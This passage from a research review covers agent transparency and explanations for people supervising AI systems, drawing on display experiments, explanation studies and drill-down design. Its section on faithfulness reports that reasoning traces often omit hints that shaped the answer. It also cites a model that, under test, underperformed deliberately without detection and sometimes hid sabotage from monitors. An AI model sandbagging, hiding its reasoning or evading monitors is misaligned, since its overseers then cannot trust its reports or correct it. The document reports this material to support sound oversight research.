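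| 2: reasoning | Dense fog reported on the main road. Factors compared: distance, visibility, road surface. | Whether the assistant has left out something she knows about |
| 3: predictions and uncertainty | Arrival at 18:40 by the valley road or 19:10 by the main road. The fog report is an hour old. If the fog has cleared, the main road gets the tanker in at 18:30. | Whether to ring somebody on the main road before she decides |

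Suppose the valley road crosses a bridge that cannot carry a full tanker. With the level 1 screen, the dispatcher will catch the mistake only if she happens to think of the bridge. With the level 2 screen, she can see that the assistant compared three factors and that weight was not one of them.

In Endsley's theory, projection builds on perception and comprehension. The SAT model's levels are more independent, and Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and the predicted outcome. The SAT levels also describe what the screen shows rather than what the person understands, so a dispatcher who knows the roads well could forecast the arrival time from the level 1 screen alone.

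The model's designers did not expect transparency to increase trust, because a screen that shows that an assistant is unreliable should make people trust it less. They expected workload to increase because people would have more to read, although a system could offset this by doing calculations for them. Their follow-up paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), adds communication from the person to the agent. If the dispatcher learns that the fog has lifted, she should be able to tell the assistant to ignore the fog and plan again, an ability Preece and Cerutti call tellability.

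### The Mercado experiment

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) is the most cited test of the model. College students each played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, with help from a simulated planning agent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the task in detail. Before each mission, the students monitored the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant. The agent then recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. The students had to choose between the plans by weighing the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each.

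Each student used three displays, with eight missions on each:

- The basic display showed only the plan, such as which vehicle would search which sector.
- The second display added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges showed factors such as speed and coverage.
- The third display added uncertainty, using see-through wedges and vehicle icons and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

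In three of every eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A student who always accepted Plan A would have been right five times out of eight.

| Change to the display | Accepting Plan A when it was right | Rejecting Plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reasons | up 11% | up 12% |
| Adding uncertainty as well | up a further 2% | up a further 14% |

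These increases are most likely in percentage points, since researchers usually compare two rates by subtraction. Bhaskara gives correct acceptance rates of 87% and 89% for the second and third displays, but that is an increase of two percentage points or 2.3% in relative terms, too similar to show which measure was used. The distinction hardly matters for correct acceptance, because the rate with the basic display would be about 76% if the increases are in percentage points and 78% if they are relative. It could matter more for correct rejection. For example, a relative increase of 12% from a rate of 50% would be only six percentage points.

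If the figures are percentage points, adding reasons gave each student about 0.9 more correct decisions in eight missions (0.11 × 5 + 0.12 × 3). Adding uncertainty gave about 0.5 more (0.02 × 5 + 0.14 × 3), and about four-fifths of that gain came from rejecting wrong plans. The uncertainty display made the students better at telling right plans from wrong ones. If it had only made them more suspicious, they would also have rejected more of the right plans.

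The agent in this experiment was wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate. If the agent were wrong in only one of every 20 missions and the students behaved the same way, adding the agent's reasons to the display would still raise the share of correct decisions by about 11 percentage points. Adding its uncertainty would raise the share by 2.6 points, compared with 6.5 in the experiment. A designer might still want to show uncertainty, because accepting a wrong plan can do much more harm than rejecting a right one.

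The students' trust rose with each level of transparency, while their workload and response times did not. These results are encouraging, but the agent was simulated, so the researchers could write its reasons and uncertainties themselves. A real AI system may not have an equally accurate account of its reasoning to display. The third display also combined predictions with uncertainty, so it's unclear from the experiment how much each contributed.

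Kimberly Stowers and colleagues replicated the experiment with predictions and uncertainty on separate displays. According to their 2018 paper, the students again performed best with everything on the screen, and again their workload did not rise, but this time they took longer to respond. Mercado and colleagues had put much of the information on the map, whereas Stowers and colleagues moved it to a separate area below, mostly as text and sliding bars. The students may have been slower partly because they had to look in two places.

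### Whether the benefits hold elsewhere

Mercado and colleagues measured decisions, which can improve without any gain in awareness. A study by Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues, described in the 2018 paper, measured awareness directly. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They used four displays and answered SAGAT-style questions about the robot. Adding predictions to the display improved their comprehension of the robot's actions and their forecasts of its future state, but adding information about uncertainty did not help further. The effects were modest, accounting for around 6% of the variation in scores.

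The better forecasts are unsurprising, because the display that improved them already contained the robot's predicted resource use and arrival time. People also understood the robot's actions better when they could see where those actions would lead, even though the robot's main reason for acting was on the screen with or without the predictions. An earlier experiment on people supervising a robot, *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction With An Autonomous Robotic Agent* (2015), found no improvement in situational awareness from extra information.

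Reviews that combine many experiments also disagree. The National Academies cite a 2022 review of 15 studies in which Wickens and colleagues found significant support for using transparency to counter out-of-the-loop problems. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues also associated transparency with more accurate use of automation, but not with slower decisions or higher perceived workload. But Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies of task performance in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

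Rajabiyazdi's result comes from ten varied studies, which may be too few to detect a moderate average benefit, so it doesn't show that transparency has no effect. An average would also hide the differences if some displays help and others get in the way. Van de Merwe and colleagues, who systematically reviewed this research, point out that the type of work influences what designers show and how. A sentence about fog and a diagram of a reactor's safety systems both count as transparency, but there is little reason to expect the same benefit from them.

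Few of these experiments used people who do the job for a living. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* is an exception, with three experiments on licensed crews in full nuclear plant simulators. In the first two, displays showed what individual automated components, such as controllers and protection systems, were doing, and the crews appeared to benefit. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. The researchers claim the benefit only for component automation, but software that runs a whole procedure is closer to the AI agents that people now supervise.

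The stakes of a decision also affect how people use a decision aid. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft and colleagues used money to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with the help of a fallible decision aid. They could check its advice with a calculator, but incurred a penalty for doing so. When more was at stake, they checked the advice more often and were more likely to reject it when it was wrong. Students with nothing to lose may therefore make less use of a transparent display than a dispatcher who is responsible for a tanker and its driver.

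In the recent paper *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues note that researchers have usually added information to a display that also recommends a decision. The recommendation may encourage people to defer to the system, which could hide some of the benefit of the information. Their experiment therefore varies the information and the recommendation separately. For the dispatcher, this would mean comparing the screen in the table with one that shows the fog, the roads and the arrival times but leaves the choice of route to her.

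*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use and Corresponding Attitudes* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments with 208 and 163 participants. As the title indicates, people's use of the automation depended on how often it failed, how it failed, and how transparent it was. In Verhagen's simulations, the effects of transparency and explanation depended on how much the person and the agent needed each other to do the task. People also took more moral responsibility for decisions when the agent described the possible consequences, which is level 3 information.

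### When more information makes things worse

In research for the US Army, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied how the amount of reasoning on a screen affects complacency. The 2018 paper describes two of the group's experiments. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated environment while doing several other tasks, and the researchers deliberately kept them busy. An agent called RoboLeader recommended changes of route in one of three ways:

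- With no reasoning, it only recommended the change.
- With medium reasoning, it added a cause, such as dense fog ahead.
- With high reasoning, it also gave the time of the report behind the recommendation, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, participants had information about the original route but not about the new one. Adding the cause seemed to reduce complacent behaviour and improve their choices, without increasing perceived workload. When the message also gave the time of the report, results were similar to those with no reasoning. In Bhaskara's review, the pattern is weaker for part of this work. Participants' combined rate of correct decisions was only marginally higher with the cause than without it, and did not differ between medium and high reasoning.

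People need to know how old a report is when they judge an AI output, so this result is a problem for designers who want to display the age. The researchers suspect that ambiguity caused the problem. An hour-old fog report could mean that the fog has probably lifted or that it has had an hour to thicken, and a busy person has no time to work out which. If they are right, a designer should state what the age implies. "The fog may have cleared: last report an hour ago" is longer than "1 hour" but requires less interpretation. The experiments did not test this wording, so its benefit remains a reasonable guess.

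In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, so they could check the agent's recommendations themselves. When the agent gave reasons, people who scored low on a questionnaire about their tendency towards complacency did better than high scorers. The reasons seemed to hurt high scorers more than they helped anyone. People inclined to accept recommendations may stop checking them once they see a reason.

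### Trust and workload

The experiments' results vary most for trust and workload. The table also includes an experiment by Tove Helldin and colleagues on classifying targets and one by Alexander Kunze and colleagues on people taking over from automation.

| Experiment | Information added | Performance or awareness | Trust | Workload and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado | Reasons, then uncertainty | Better decisions | Rose | No extra workload or delay |
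| Stowers | Predictions, then uncertainty | Best with all the information | Rose | No extra workload, but slower |
| Selkowitz | Reasons, predictions, then uncertainty | Better awareness with predictions | Highest with predictions | No extra workload |
| Helldin | Sensor accuracy and uncertainty | Better classification | Rose | More workload and slower |
| Kunze | Uncertainty | Better takeovers | Improved | More workload |
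| Wright, first experiment | A cause, then the report's time | Best with the cause alone | Lowest with the cause alone | No extra workload from the cause |

Wright's participants trusted the agent least when they performed best. A designer who chose the display with the highest trust scores would have picked one of the two that led to worse performance. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose although the agent was wrong three times in eight. The 2018 paper suggests that people come to trust an agent that shows its uncertainty because it seems to recognize its own limits. That may be right, but *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found no further rise in trust when uncertainty was added to the display. Trust may depend as much on what people learn about the agent from the display as on how much the display shows.

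The workload results are less contradictory than they seem, because the effect of extra information depends on the task. The information takes effort to read, but it can save the user from working something out. For example, a predicted arrival time saves a dispatcher a calculation, while a list of sensor accuracies gives her another one to do. Most of the experiments found no increase in workload, although the model's designers had expected one in 2014. This is good evidence that a few well-chosen additions need not overload people, but the displays were small and the experiments were short.

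### Showing uncertainty

Researchers have tried several ways of showing uncertainty. In Selkowitz's experiment, one solid red block beside a half-transparent one meant that the robot would certainly use some resources and might use more. A hazard whose position was uncertain had a larger, fainter area around it on the map. Mercado's display also described the uncertainty in words, which made its source clear. An operator who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" knows what to find out. If she saw only "confidence: 70%", she would know just that something may be wrong.

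People do not necessarily like these additions. Mercado and colleagues found that perceived usability rose, but *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a study of the interface that Stowers and colleagues used, reported that people seemed to find the agent less usable when it displayed uncertainty, even though they performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface. A company that tests its screen only by asking customers what they prefer could therefore remove something that helps them.

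A display can show only the uncertainty that the system has estimated. If the route-planning assistant has no information about bridges, its display won't show any uncertainty about the one in the valley, and the dispatcher may take the lack of a warning as reassurance. The National Academies call for particular effort to show when a system is near the limits of what it can handle, including limits that the system cannot detect. Listing the inputs that a system used, as Endsley and Wickens both recommend, partly solves this problem because the dispatcher can notice that bridge data is missing.

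### Before, during or after the operation

Endsley thinks transparency has to come in real time, because operators need current information on the screen to correct a mental model that is out of date when the system changes. Miller (2021), as summarised by the National Academies, disagrees. He argues that people in demanding military operations will be too busy to review and evaluate an AI system's performance as they go, so they have to get the information beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings.

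The participants in Wright's first experiment were very busy, yet a few words about fog seemed to help them without adding to their perceived workload. Miller's argument therefore seems too strong for short messages. But adding one detail that needed interpretation removed the benefit, much as Miller would predict.

The disagreement is smaller if one asks how quickly each piece of information changes. The assistant consistently ignores bridge weights, so the dispatcher should learn this in training, when she has time to think about which routes it affects. No briefing can include the loss of the weather feed at 18:05, so the screen has to show it. The reasons the assistant preferred the valley road on three clear days last week can wait for a debriefing. A briefing can also describe changes to the system if its maker updates it once a month, but Endsley's case for real-time information is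 much stronger if the system adapts during the operation.

Deciding whether to show the system's reasons is harder when time is short. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that an operator in a hurry could do without them, but adding reasons produced the largest overall gain in Mercado's experiment, and in Wright's experiment the benefit came from stating a single cause. Neither experiment varied how long people had to decide. The National Academies call for research on which information people need before, during and after each type of operation, and on whether the screen should show it continuously, in sequence or only on demand.

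## Explanations of why the AI produced an output

A loan officer who reviews an AI system's recommendation usually has more time than a dispatcher whose tanker is nearing a junction, so she can read an explanation before she decides. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, sort explanations by the three levels of situational awareness:

- Level 1 (perception) covers what the system did or is doing, including its inputs and its output.
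- Level 2 (comprehension) covers why it did this and what that means for the system's goals.
- Level 3 (projection) covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what would have to change for a different result.

SAFE-AI has levels similar to those of the SAT model for live displays, but it starts from the person's job rather than from what an agent can report about itself. Designers break the job down as they would for SAGAT and choose explanations that give the person the information each decision requires. They can then test the result with SAGAT-style questions about the system.

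Level 2 is hard to reach because people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. The loan officer may want to know why the system refused this applicant but approved the applicant's brother, or why it refused the loan instead of offering a smaller one. One list of reasons may answer neither question. Even a good answer at level 2 doesn't guarantee level 3, since the officer can know that debts counted against the applicant without knowing how much lower they would have to be for the system to approve the loan.

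SAFE-AI was proposed without being tested in an experiment. It covers only awareness of the AI system, not of the rest of the situation, such as whether the applicant can repay the loan.

### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose the bank's system gives an applicant one point for every £1,000 of yearly income. It subtracts two points for every £1,000 of debt and ten for each payment missed in the past year. It recommends a loan if the score is 10 or more. This applicant earns £32,000, owes £10,000 and has one missed payment. Her score is 32 − 20 − 10 = 2, so the system recommends refusal.

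A feature ranking compares her with an average applicant, who in this example earns £35,000, owes £4,000, has missed no payments and scores 27. It attributes a share of the 25-point gap between their scores to each input. A counterfactual describes a change to her inputs that would reverse the result.

| Explanation | What the officer reads | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ranking | Debts cost the applicant 12 points, the missed payment 10 and her income 3 | Which change would reverse the result |
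| Counterfactual | The system would recommend the loan if she owed £6,000, or if she had missed no payment | Whether either change would make her more likely to repay |
| Similar example | A past borrower with nearly the same income, debts and payment record stopped paying after seven months | How often such borrowers stop paying |
| Written rationale | "Her debts are high for her income, and a recent missed payment suggests she may struggle" | Whether these reasons produced the result |

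With only the ranking, the officer might tell the applicant that her debts are the main problem and not notice that the missed payment alone decides the case. The similar example gives the officer a real person to compare with the applicant, and the officer may remember that this person had lost his job. The rationale is the easiest to read, but a language model could write it from the application form without access to the score.

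Suppose the applicant did pay, but a computer failure at her bank delayed the payment. All four explanations mention a missed payment, which gives the officer a reason to ask about it. None of them can show the officer that the record is wrong, because they are all based on it.

### The lesson of MYCIN

An explanation can report a system's reasoning accurately and still be a poor explanation. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred if-then rules. A doctor could ask why it needed a fact or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the relevant rules. These explanations were accurate because the displayed rules were the ones the program used.

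William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and in 1983 he explained why students learned so little from them. One rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but the program didn't contain this reason because it could reach the right answer without it. A student who had learned only the rule could not judge whether to break it for a child with a life-threatening infection and no other suitable drug.

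The loan system's feature ranking has the same gap. It shows accurately that a missed payment lowers the score by ten points, but not why lenders care about missed payments. The officer needs that reason to decide whether the penalty should apply to someone whose bank was at fault.

### Whether the explanation is faithful

The argument that explanations remedy opaque outputs has four premises: the explanation is faithful, the user reads it, reading it improves her understanding, and better understanding improves her decisions.

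It is easy to give a faithful explanation of the loan score, because anyone can read the formula, but harder for a large neural network. LIME, a common technique, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single case and ranks that model's features. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) warn that such approximations may miss part of what the original model does, and that small changes in the input can produce different explanations. If two applicants differ only by £100 of income and the system gives different main reasons for their scores, the officer should doubt both reasons.

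Language models explain their answers by default, but an explanation may have little to do with how the model produced the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) treats these explanations as arguments for why the answer is correct, not necessarily as accounts of why the model gave it.

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can omit something that influenced the answer, even though it seems more trustworthy because it comes first. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its trace mentioned the hint on average 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39%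 for DeepSeek R1.

Suppose a branch manager has written "I'd turn this one down" on a loan file. A language model reads the file and recommends refusal, and its reasoning trace mentions only the applicant's debts and missed payment. The loan officer thinks she has an independent second opinion, but the model may have based its recommendation on the manager's note.

Anthropic's figures show that a user can't conclude something had no influence on an answer just because the trace doesn't mention it. They do not show that most traces are false, because the researchers counted only the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Newer models have also since replaced both of the ones they tested.

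Newer models have not clearly improved on this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model has more control over what it writes in its traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed within ordinary text, and found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

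These findings show that users won't necessarily get a fuller record from a more capable model. They come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show how often an ordinary trace omits the real reason for a loan decision. A user who sees only a summary of the trace also has less information than OpenAI's monitors, which cover the full text.

Future traces may contain even less of a model's reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass intermediate results through the same layers several times before it produces any text. The safety experts in the article worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

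The officer can partly check a trace by using Anthropic's method. She removes the manager's note and runs the case again several times. If the refusals mostly disappear, the note influenced the output, whether or not the trace mentioned it. But this works only for influences she thinks to test.

### Whether people read it

Most experiments on explanations avoid the problem of faithfulness by using simulated systems or simple rules, so that the explanation fits the output by design. These experiments are therefore a favourable test of the other three premises.

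Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people seldom weigh each explanation and instead form a general view of how good the AI is. They recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals, and asked them to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, and it correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, along with the carbohydrate saving and flavour match of four replacements.

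Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs meant to make them think first. Depending on the design, they had to choose for themselves before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

| Result | No AI | Plain explanation | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
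| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Anyone could have caught them by comparing its list of ingredients with the picture. Most people with plain explanations apparently didn't do this, and the group did far worse on these meals than people with no AI.

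Forcing people to think reduced overreliance when they made the first choice, but on the full decision overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance. Results across all the meals didn't improve either. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, so the totals imply that when it was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with plain explanations and 67% when forced to think. People forced to think rejected more bad advice, and probably some good advice too. That trade is reasonable when accepting a wrong output is much worse than rejecting a right one.

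Participants found the forcing designs more complex than plain explanations. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more from the forcing designs, so an organisation that introduces the designs may help its most careful reviewers most.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people ignore explanations when checking them takes too much effort for the likely benefit. In the first of their five studies, 340 people tried to find which of a maze's four possible exits was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

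In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance, although the researchers had expected a benefit in the medium ones. It reduced overreliance in the largest (50-by-50) mazes, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size. Later studies in the same paper found less overreliance when the explanation was easier to check and when correct answers earned more money. A route written out as "left, up, right, up" took more effort to check than a highlighted one.

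On this cost-benefit argument, checking is worthwhile roughly when p × q × L > c, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check catches the mistake, L is the loss from accepting it, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose the loan system is wrong in 5% of cases, each mistake costs the bank £2,000, and a review catches 80% of mistakes. A review then saves the bank £80 on average, so it isn't worth doing if it takes £100 of the officer's time. It would be worth doing if an explanation let her do an equally good review for £25.

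If the system's error rate fell to 1%, the review would be worth £16 and she would sensibly skip it again. Overreliance can therefore become more common as AI improves. In practice, people weigh their own effort and potential losses, which may differ from the bank's figures.

People can check an AI's explanation of a route through a maze by looking at the walls. If the AI explains a refused loan by citing a recorded missed payment, the loan officer would need to compare the record with a bank statement to check it.

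### Whether it improves awareness

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured awareness directly. Forty-eight people watched a person and a robot build a house together in the computer game Minecraft. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted them to ask SAGAT questions about what the robot was doing, what it took into account and what it would do next. Each participant watched three episodes of about ten minutes: one without explanations, one with a short phrase about the robot's current decision, and one with the decision tree that controlled the robot.

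Explanations did not improve perception, probably because participants could already see the robot's view of the game. Both types of explanation improved comprehension, but only the decision tree improved projection. This fits SAFE-AI's claim that knowing why a system did something is not enough to predict what it will do next.

The result is good evidence that a faithful explanation can improve awareness of an AI system. However, each tree had only four possible outcomes, and few real systems have a complete set of rules that would fit in the corner of a screen. The participants also had no task other than watching.

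In a second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house with the robot themselves, as fast as they could. The 13 slower players, whom the researchers called novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation. The decision tree did not speed them up, although it had produced the best awareness scores in the first experiment. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations. The researchers think these experts already had a good enough idea of what a helpful robot would do, so reading about it only distracted them.

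The researchers divided the players into novices and experts after seeing how quickly each one built the house alone. Both groups were small, so the contrast between them needs a larger test. Across all players, the robot with the decision tree was rated as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation, even though the tree did not make players faster.

### Whether it improves decisions

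Many early studies reported that explanations improved decisions, but in most of them the AI was much more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites one in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%, so people would have done better by accepting every AI answer. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that persuades people to agree with it improves their score, even if they don't understand the AI.

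To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases in the review or a short argument for the answer.

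On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, not significantly different from the 88% reached by those who also saw highlighted phrases. In the other two tasks, the AI's help also improved accuracy, but explanations again added no significant further gain. Accuracy was no better with explanations written by people.

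These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point on its correct answers offsets a loss of about five points on its wrong ones. On the book reviews, however, people's accuracy when the AI was wrong rose by 5%, perhaps because its mistakes were obvious enough that people learned to rely on it less.

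One-sided evidence may explain part of the harm. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, highlighting the praise makes the ending easier to miss. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

In Mercado's experiment with unmanned vehicles, by contrast, the agent's reasons helped students reject wrong plans. This is probably because the students could compare those reasons with intelligence reports and the commander's intent, whereas Bansal's participants had only the text that the AI had already read. A loan officer who can talk to the applicant, rather than relying only on the application form, has a similar way to check an AI's reasons.

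If this is right, information about the situation may be as useful as an explanation of the AI. Srivastava and Feigh tested this with 180 people who decided whether a spacecraft should attempt to land a probe on Mars. Everyone studied charts of the planned descent and decided, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. The AI was right in six missions out of ten and failed in certain weather. One group received no further help, a second saw information about the probe's position, the weather and its angle of entry, a third read a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation, and a fourth received both.

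People without further help made the right decision about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% in the other three groups. Context and explanation did not differ significantly. Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context reduces overreliance, because people who had only the explanation changed their minds to match the AI slightly more often. They also report that people with context were better at identifying the conditions in which the AI failed.

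The evidence that context reduces overreliance more than explanations do is weak. Changing one's mind to match the AI is not overreliance when the AI is right. The statistical test shows that there was some difference among the four groups, but not whether context and explanation differed from each other, and the published p-value is far smaller than the roughly 0.02 that corresponds to the test statistic. The data for the context-only and no-help groups came from earlier experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to all four groups at the same time. The AI failed in certain weather, so showing people the weather gave them the clue they needed to judge when it might be wrong.

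Related experiments support the same conclusion. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) found that awareness of the task environment seemed to protect people from overreliance, and in one phase people with more of it trusted the AI's capabilities less. Context is also easier to provide than an explanation of a neural network, because the system already has the information as input. With context, the loan officer would see the payment history itself beside the ten-point penalty.

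Designers could also choose explanations based on what the person is missing. Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) has adapted SHAP, a widely used method for ranking features, to highlight information that complements the person's own. An officer who always looks at debts but often overlooks short employment would see the employment record highlighted, even if debts had a larger effect on the score. This could improve her decisions only if she read the record and was able to check it.

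### Explanations written by language models

Most of these experiments used highlighted words, short phrases or simple routes as explanations. Language models produce fluent paragraphs instead, and Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to such paragraphs. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Participants treated contradictions as a warning sign and looked for sources to check the details.

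In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers prepared its responses in advance with real AI tools, and varied whether the answer was correct, whether it included an explanation, and whether it linked to sources.

| Added to the answer | When the answer was correct | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
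| Explanation | People relied on it more | People relied on it more |
| Sources | People relied on it more, though the effect was smaller than for explanations | People relied on it less |

Both additions made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. With explanations, people also accepted more wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues had found the same pattern with older systems five years earlier, so more fluent explanations have not solved the problem.

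Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. If a rationale for refusing the loan mentioned "a clean payment record" in one sentence and "a recent missed payment" in the next, the officer would have good reason to question it. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planned these, so something else about those three questions may have made people more cautious. If a model's explanations became more consistent, people would also lose this warning, even though its answers might be no better.

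Sources were the only addition that helped with both correct and wrong answers. They can be inaccurate or irrelevant, and people in an earlier study of AI-assisted search rarely clicked on them. But a source lets the user compare the model's answer with something the model did not write.

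## Drill-down from an output to its evidence

A link to a source helps only the people who open it. Drill-down is meant to keep evidence available without making everyone read all of it.

The idea of drill-down is older than its use in AI. *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996) states it as a rule for exploring large collections of data: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Shneiderman had rediscovered the rule in ten projects. The user first sees the whole collection, then zooms in on the part that interests her and filters out the rest. When a few dozen items remain, she clicks on one to see its details. In LifeLines, one of Shneiderman's examples, clicking on a medication in a patient's history brings up the related visit report, prescription and lab test.

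Shneiderman's user starts from an overview and does her own filtering, and anything she filters out is still in the collection. By the time the analyst at the base sees the word "threat", an AI system has already filtered the data. If she clicks on the label, she may find the radar track and the camera picture that the system used, but not the delivery schedule that it never received. Drill-down for AI therefore has to show the inputs the system used and list the ones that were missing.

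Shneiderman also wanted software to keep a history of users' actions so that they could retrace their steps. Most prototypes of the time kept no such history. With AI, the history has to include the system's steps too. Steven Wark and colleagues describe such a record in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), the proceedings of an OZCHI workshop. Their example is AIM, a system that lets one operator supervise more than a dozen unmanned vehicles. AIM records every report, assessment and task, along with what produced each one and which earlier items it was based on.

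An operator who wants to know why AIM suggests reassessing an aircraft's task can follow the record back to the updated intelligence report behind the suggestion. The software can also follow the record forwards to find everything affected by a change to one report. For the fused marketplace alert, a record like this would show that the audio software had received the video software's result, so the two sources were not independent as they had seemed. Wark and colleagues demonstrate the method but do not test whether it improves operators' understanding.

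### Fixed order or on demand

A designer who has several layers of information to present must decide whether the system or the user controls the order. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compares sequential transparency, in which users step through the agent's explanation in a fixed order, with demand-driven transparency, in which they request the information they want. A fixed order guarantees that every user comes to the important warning, but it also makes experts read what they already know.

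The team published figures from an early version of the work in the OZCHI proceedings. Thirty-six students used unmanned vehicles to watch over sites on land and at sea. An agent proposed two plans, and the students had to choose the better one or reject both. Each proposal had three levels of information behind it: the inputs as the agent perceived them, what it inferred from them, and what it predicted. In the on-demand version, students chose which tabs to open.

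| Measure | Fixed order | On demand | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 50.56% | 55.00% | 0.31 |
| Response time | 64.99 | 55.46 | 0.04 |
| Trust | 3.66 | 4.04 | 0.01 |
| Usability | 2.13 | 2.23 | 0.25 |

Students with on-demand control over the information responded faster and trusted the agent more. Their response time was about 15% lower in relative terms, though the table in the proceedings lists it as a percentage of an unspecified quantity.

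A study of 36 students is too small to establish the team's conclusion that performance held up. If half of them used each version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in performance runs from about −12 to +21 percentage points, so on-demand access could have made decisions noticeably worse or much better. The higher trust isn't reassuring either, because students using either version were right only about half the time.

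Students presumably saved time by leaving some tabs closed. This is harmless if those tabs held nothing relevant, but a user can't always tell without opening them. An analyst who doesn't suspect that fog has blocked the camera has no reason to open the tab that lists the inputs. A sensible compromise is to automatically show anything that would change the decision, such as a missing input, and show the rest on demand.

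In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied how people react to different amounts of detail. Their E-meter rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. In the first of two studies, 74 people used two versions of the E-meter while writing about emotional experiences. One version showed only an overall rating on a gauge, while the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating.

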